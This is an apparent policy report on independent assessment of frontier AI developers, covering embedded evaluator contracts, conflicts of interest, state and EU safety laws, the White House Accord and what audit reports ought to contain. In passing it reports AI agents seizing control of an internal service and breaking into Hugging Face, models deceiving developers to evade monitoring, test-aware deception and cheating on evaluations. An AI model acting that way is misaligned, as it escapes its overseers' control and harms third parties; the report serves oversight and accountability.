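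Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but readers may learn that the company refused to confirm something without learning what it was.

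Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because an internal-only model did most of the damage in July. An assessor working under similar terms could discover that an internal model was badly misaligned and have no right to tell anyone outside OpenAI.

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and be transparent about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet at least part of the request for transparency, since METR can question redactions publicly.

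### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about independence. A company can pick an evaluator whose methods are unlikely to expose its worst problem. OpenAI also approves individual members of the evaluation team in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but some of the critics have no such dispute.

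Commercial ties are also a concern. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the companies already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A critical report could therefore put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are unsettled and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

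Goodfire is the clearest example at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire some reason to stay on good terms with it.

Apollo's history with OpenAI is a milder problem. The two have jointly tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming. This gives Apollo's staff useful knowledge of OpenAI's models, but they may end up assessing methods they helped to test.

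OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all its assessors payment or free use of its models, and never to make either conditional on the results. Some assessors declined the money. Even an unpaid evaluator may let the company influence the published text. METR was not paid for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

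*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

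This plan would largely solve the problem of a company choosing and paying its own assessor, but not the problem of access. It also relies on companies agreeing to pay for assessors they cannot choose, which they have little reason to do unless a law or an insurer requires it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

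OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not publicly explained what else happened.

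The researchers consider these reasons a pretext. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much with outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warns that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be fired next.

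Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to fire someone who leaks secrets, and privacy or legal advice may prevent it from giving details. But OpenAI has published no evidence that would let anyone check its account, and the researchers say they received nothing in writing.

Whatever the reason for the firings, they could make embedded evaluation less effective. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who saw a colleague lose his job after working with METR may say as little as possible. In a letter on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to bringing in evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to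 safety* (2026).

### Does OpenAI's programme meet its pledge?

Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could use Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an unlisted employee with a complaint about management would have good reason not to contact Apollo.

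Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be one of the most basic questions for an auditor. Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". He may have reason to judge OpenAI harshly, but Transluce, which is taking part in the programme, also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

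OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy that commitment, but Altman's pledge went further than the commitment did.

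Developers have good reasons to limit access. Evaluators could reveal valuable research methods to a competitor, by taking a job there or mentioning the methods in conversation. Evaluators' computer systems may also be easier to break into than the developer's. The dispute is difficult because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a new training method may give a developer an advantage over its rivals and also make its models more likely to deceive people.

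Some restrictions are easy to justify on these grounds. Using company devices makes files harder to copy but doesn't stop evaluators from finding problems. Full access to Slack would expose personnel matters and business plans unrelated to safety, though a company could let evaluators search particular channels. The approved list of employees is harder to defend. Apollo's staff have already agreed to confidentiality rules, and formal conversations must be recorded, so the list adds limited protection for secrets but gives OpenAI considerable influence over whom evaluators hear from.

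Anthropic's agreement with METR also weakens the case for OpenAI's tighter terms. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and competes for the same customers, but says it gives METR access close to that of its own risk assessors. This comparison relies mainly on Anthropic's description, and Reuters reported the terms without comment from METR. OpenAI calls its current agreements a first phase, so it may offer similar access later, but for now its assessors do not have employee-like access in any ordinary sense.

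### Published results and other developers

By early December, none of OpenAI's four assessors appeared to have published findings under the November agreements. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability, but no date for its final report was public.

Anthropic's programme has produced more, although not all of it came from the new arrangement. On 20 October, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and on 5 November it published a review of the section on automated research. The investigation behind the November review must have begun well before Anthropic announced its tiers. METR's finding on the automated-research threshold is good evidence that it can publish an unwelcome conclusion, though Anthropic's redactions limited how closely readers could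 check the reasoning.

Apollo suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The contracts already show access and resources fairly clearly. Influence will take longer to judge, and the clearest evidence would be a case where a company delayed or changed a model because of what an embedded evaluator found.

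Google, Meta and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) have signed the White House Accord, but there is no public sign that any of them has an embedded programme like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report early in the year, but xAI did not take part. Outsiders therefore know least about the internal practices of xAI, which also scored poorly in the public rankings.

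## What do laws and government agreements require?

Developers can decline to have an embedded evaluator, but they must follow the law. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on how frontier developers manage severe risks, and six companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. The state laws mostly require companies to write and follow a safety framework. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

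### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

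A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

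The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but a company that barely uses them could presumably comply by saying so. Once the company publishes its framework, however, breaking it is a violation, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The company can still weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That should make it harder to change the framework quietly, as Zhu found developers often do.

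The ten topics cover the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They do not mention the decision to train a model further, or training data, which separate disclosure laws cover. The security topic is about people who steal or alter unreleased weights. An agent that breaks out of a test environment comes under the internal use topic, if it comes under any.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. For models in internal use, the developer instead sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

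SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report a grave danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Outside evaluators are not among the protected recipients. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say the company objected to their contact with outside safety organisations. Even if they are right, this part of the law might not help them, though other California employment law could.

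### What California counts as an incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
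- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are so high that a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of a leading model, and the developer would have no duty to report the theft unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. The item on deception comes closest to covering it, but would have applied only if OpenAI or the state had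 concluded that the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The reporting deadline matters as well as the definition. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the law had covered the earlier event, California's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July to report it, a week after the attack ended. The 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois have chosen would have required a report by 8 July. Officials would then have had three days to act before the attack began, though nobody can know whether they would have done so.

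OpenAI has since asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Its August proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also called for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own security. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident centres on harm to third parties, so a takeover of its own software service might still not qualify.

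### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders have little evidence of what SB 53 has achieved, because the state receives the most revealing reports in confidence. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study so far, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence that helps them decide. It lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, so that government can check their claims. This "trust but verify" approach takes its name and principles from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for the state.

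According to the Carnegie study, a year after the law passed, California still has basic choices to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They conclude that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents and a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

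Several contributors to the study have a professional stake in these questions. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a third works for Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. They know the subject well, but readers should consider these ties when weighing the study's recommendations for more evaluation.

Critics argue that California trusts developers without verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", when verified compliance is what matters. The text of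 SB 53 supports these criticisms, since the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, left audits out of SB 53 but said in February 2026 that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

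### California's rules for auditors

California began preparing for AI audits in 2026 but did not require any. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. This account comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose members testified at hearings on both bills.

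How widely AB 1405 applies depends on what counts as an audit. An earlier draft of the California bill defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires. Under that definition, the register would have little effect on frontier safety until a statute required frontier safety audits. A wider definition could also cover voluntary work, such as METR's reviews, and require small nonprofits to register before doing it.

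On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened by executive order in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under the recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

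The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. They would address two of the biggest gaps in SB 53 by giving auditors a standard that the company didn't write and by starting the checks before release. They would also require far more technical staff than a system in which officials mainly receive reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act uses largely the same definitions as SB 53 and also requires frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)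 notes that the act requires no audits and, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower provisions.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It also repeats most of California's framework requirements almost word for word. The framework and audit duties both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty starts.

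The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a consulting firm could audit a developer that also pays it large fees for other work, as Enron paid Arthur Andersen.

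Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and may stop them from copying documents or taking notes. The audit clause covers materials but gives no explicit right to interview employees or run tests on a model. An auditor might argue that interviews and tests are necessary for the audit, but the company could dispute this.

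The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. The text gives them no clear right to demand the full report, so the auditor may know things about the company's safety that the regulator doesn't.

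The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. Yet Illinois accepts a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

An unfavourable audit has no automatic consequence, and the Act gives nobody the power to stop a release because of what an auditor found. The Attorney General may seek penalties on the same scale as New York's if the company has broken its own framework, made false statements or failed to publish or report what the Act requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

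The three laws are similar enough that large developers can mostly prepare for them together. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because states are building what could become a national standard. This arrangement may not last. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that more states could adopt their own definitions, and cites a Michigan bill that would cover companies based on how much they spend. In December 2025, President Trump also signed an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

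### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies more broadly than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for providers. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

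The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

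Under that chapter, a company writes a framework and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. The framework must set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including measurable tiers of risk, and specify when the company will run lighter tests between full assessments. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, so it comes closer than the state laws to covering all three parts of a developer's work.

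The company must also prepare a model report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the results of the company's risk assessment, its safeguards, and its reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is much like a safety case, and the company must update it if something undermines the reasoning. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, proposes that auditors use the report as a common file because it includes independent evaluations of the model and independent reviews of its security. A developer could then prepare one body of evidence for several governments.

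The Code calls for independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. A company can skip it for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe on that risk as a model that has already been through the full process. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few specialists are available, the second exception could become important, and the AI Office would need to check how seriously a company had searched.

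The Code's incident reporting is also broader than California's. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt, and sets a five-day deadline for the first report. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack better than any of California's four categories. But the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

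The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a company, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its interface or source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

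The AI Office sees much more than the public does, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europeans therefore have to trust that the office has enough skilled staff to read the full reports critically.

### The White House Accord

No comparable federal law exists in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

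1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks in particular at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
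4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that management deals with the problems.

Banks and other regulated businesses use much the same structure. It is useful because bad news should reach directors even if managers would prefer to release a model quickly. The structure also covers training, which the state laws largely leave out.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set a timetable, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

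The Accord leaves most of an auditor's job undefined. It doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, what access an auditor needs, which methods to use or what the board must do about a serious finding, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Under the Accord's text, an outside auditor assesses a company's controls, but the White House statement of 3 December refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which could be a different job. A company might reasonably claim to have met the commitment with anything from a short review to a team of embedded evaluators.

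Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. Its text suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. To do so, Congress would first have to answer the questions the Accord leaves open.

The table puts the same questions to each instrument.

| Instrument | Companies covered | What they must assess | Who assesses | Who sees the results | If a company fails |
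|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, under the company's own framework | The company, which must describe its use of outsiders | The public sees frameworks and summaries; the state also gets confidential reports on incidents and internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
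| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same | The company | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same | Much the same, plus compliance with the framework rules | The company, then an auditor it chooses | The public and the state receive a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
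| EU AI Act and Code, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks throughout a model's life | The company and usually external evaluators; the Commission can also test | The AI Office sees full reports; the public may see summaries | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| White House Accord, since September 2026 | Six signatories | The company's controls on its models | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator | A board committee | No legal consequence |

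### Should the law require audits?

The best argument for statutory audits is that voluntary ones reach only willing companies. Any developer could have quietly left METR's four-company review, but in Illinois a large developer that refuses an audit will be breaking the law. Without audits, a company could also violate its framework for years unless an employee or a journalist found out. The memo *AI Audits* adds that transparency alone doesn't give insurers, customers and boards the trustworthy evidence they need before something goes wrong.

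Audits may also benefit companies. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that an audit can reveal weaknesses before they lead to a lawsuit and can give customers and investors more confidence. But the requirement also faces serious objections.

One problem is that the auditing standards aren't ready. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for the safety of frontier models. The Transparency Coalition, which supports audits, names only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 and is now updating. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place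 to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Illinois partly avoids this problem by having auditors compare a company's practices with its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The law firm Akerman likens the approach to US securities law, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge the investment. But disclosure protects the public less well here than in finance, because an investor who dislikes what a company discloses can refuse to buy its shares, while someone who lives near the target of an AI-assisted attack has no such choice.

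Judging companies by their own promises also encourages them to make vague ones, and legal penalties strengthen that incentive. A company that commits to testing every new model with expert biologists breaks the law if it skips the test once, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing can hardly fail to comply. The first company's lawyers will probably prefer vaguer wording. Baseline standards like those Newsom proposes would limit how vague a company's promises could be.

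Audits can turn into box-ticking for similar reasons. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators, or evidence in court, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the process. That is sensible advice to a client, but it may lead some companies to write down less about their doubts, which are what a good auditor most needs to see.

Auditors are in short supply, and Illinois will make the shortage somewhat worse by excluding any firm with a financial interest in the developer it would audit. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff, but they know more about auditing than about AI. Firms may hire quickly to meet demand and sign off on work they don't fully understand.

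These are good reasons to limit the conclusions auditors draw from early audits and to give them time to prepare, but weaker reasons to have no audits, since auditors can still check what a company did. Illinois has left about eighteen months between the governor's signature and the first audits. If California's working groups produce usable standards in that time, auditors in both states could use them. The larger weakness in the Illinois design is that the regulator may never see the full report.

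### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also assess a company by suing it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

No court has yet tested these allegations. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how the state counted, because an agent that exceeded its permissions in a sandbox and one that broke into another company might each count as one incident. The Hugging Face attack, which fell below the reporting threshold of the state's own AI safety law, is now the best-known example in the state's case.

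OpenAI had already acknowledged gaps in its test environment and monitoring, and said it had tightened its controls. The week of the suit, it announced its agreements with four outside assessors. It said public reporting from independent assessments can give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. Neither statement addresses the allegation about OpenAI's culture or the number of incidents.

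If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers may get more access to OpenAI's internal information than any evaluator has had. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages and require its executives to answer questions under oath, and the company can't withdraw because it dislikes the questions. But a judge may keep some of the evidence secret, and a settlement could end the case before much of it becomes public. Litigation is also slow and usually begins only after something has gone wrong.

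## What should an assessment report?

Most people will learn about a developer's practices from what assessors publish. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audit reports to include certain information, but elsewhere assessors and companies largely decide what a report contains.

### The published guidance

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed advice. They want an audit report to state the audit's scope, what the auditors left out and why, and the level of assurance. It should also give the auditors' conclusions, reservations, reasoning and recommendations. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

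The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at the Forum's member companies, which build frontier models. An assessor may confirm a developer's own work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A report should state which of these the assessor did. For example, a biologist who designs tests for a company's internal use may do valuable work without checking any of the company's claims.

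Evaluators want more openness. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. It cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for assessors' conduct, as an example of suitable terms. According to Reuters, METR's October proposals also include private interviews with staff and timely publication.

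The developers' and evaluators' groups agree that assessors need relevant expertise, clear methods and some protection for sensitive information. They disagree most about access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while the letter's signatories want them to have the same access as senior staff doing comparable work. Brundage and colleagues would make access depend on the risk and on how much assurance the audit is meant to provide.

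Each group's position suits its own interests, since companies want to protect their secrets and evaluators need access to do their work. The Frontier Model Forum published its guidance almost a year before the Hugging Face breach and left standard reporting formats for later. Miles Brundage and several of his co-authors on the auditing proposal also signed the evaluators' letter, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

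### Claims, versions, access and methods

A report should first quote the claims that the assessor tested. Otherwise, readers may mistake a favourable verdict on one filter for approval of the whole company. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends stating the purpose of an evaluation and the kind of use it represents. A filter that stops ordinary users may not stop a determined attacker, so readers need to know which kind of user the assessor considered.

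The report should also give exact model versions and dates, so that readers don't apply its findings to a different model. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it noted that the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of this review, with an appendix on the differences between them.

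Assessors should list what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and which conclusions they therefore can't draw. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until its release, so it argues that assessors need access to the model's internal workings. If assessors could read only the model's answers, a finding of no deception is much weaker than it sounds.

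Assessors should also list the assumptions their verdict depends on. During its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR used a checklist to ask the company to confirm several such assumptions. METR could not publish the answers at the time, but an assessor can usually disclose at least the questions.

How assessors should score a company that refuses access is less clear. The LessWrong forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes two options. If assessors use their best guess of the risk, a company with something to hide does better by refusing. If they automatically give a bad score, the score no longer reflects what they believe about the risk, and the company can dismiss them as uninformed.

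Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A report can do this without distorting its risk estimate by recording the refusal as a separate gap. For example, it could state that the risk from internal models is probably moderate, that confidence is low, and that the company refused to provide the evidence that would have settled the question.

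The methods section should show whether the assessors chose their approach before or after seeing the results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating that an assessor could have made the model look weak or extraordinarily capable by choosing the scoring rule afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. If the assessors then change their plan, they can explain why.

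### Strengths, gaps and gate status

A report should describe strengths as precisely as weaknesses. If it lists only faults, readers can't tell a company with one serious problem from one with no safeguards, and staff may abandon a safeguard that was working. A specific finding such as "the monitoring team caught 46 of the 50 test cases we planted" is more useful to readers than a vague one such as "strong safety culture".

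An assessment report should rate the severity of each gap, or an out-of-date policy document may appear as important as an unguarded copy of the model weights. The rating should reflect how much harm could follow, how easily it could happen, and whether another safeguard would prevent it. The report should also name who chose the rating. If the company and the assessor disagree, it should include both views.

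Gate status records whether the model passed the company's own decision point, passed under an exception or failed, or whether the assessor couldn't tell. Brundage and colleagues don't list gate status under a separate heading, though one of their sample conclusions confirms that a company followed its release gate. It should have its own heading because a company can test a model well, get alarming results and release it anyway, and readers may otherwise assume that someone acted on the results.

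The assessor should then estimate the remaining risk and report it separately from compliance, because the policy itself may be weak. The Frontier Model Forum says that whether this risk is acceptable depends partly on how the company deploys the model. It also lists common errors in safety arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers won't try simple ways around a safeguard. An assessor can avoid the first error by writing "we don't know" when the evidence is insufficient.

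### Redactions, funding and remedies

Redactions can make a report look more complete or more favourable than it is. METR's Frontier Risk Report addresses this with one sentence on whether the redacted material mattered to its conclusions. A fuller statement would show where each redaction is and give the general reason for it, such as security or customer privacy.

Funding disclosures help readers judge how much an assessor could lose by criticising the company. They should cover fees, shares, free computing power and other business between the two. Readers also need to know how large the fee is relative to the assessor's income, because a payment that is trivial to a large consulting firm could keep a small nonprofit open. According to Brundage and colleagues, other fields have typically questioned an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees.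 They suspect that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few clients. Until the field agrees on a limit, assessors can publish the percentage of their annual fees that comes from the company.

For each gap, the report should recommend a repair, name who is responsible, set a deadline and explain how someone will check the result. Otherwise, readers may mistake a promise to fix a problem for a completed repair. METR's published summary of its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments is a useful precedent. According to METR, the summary covers both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

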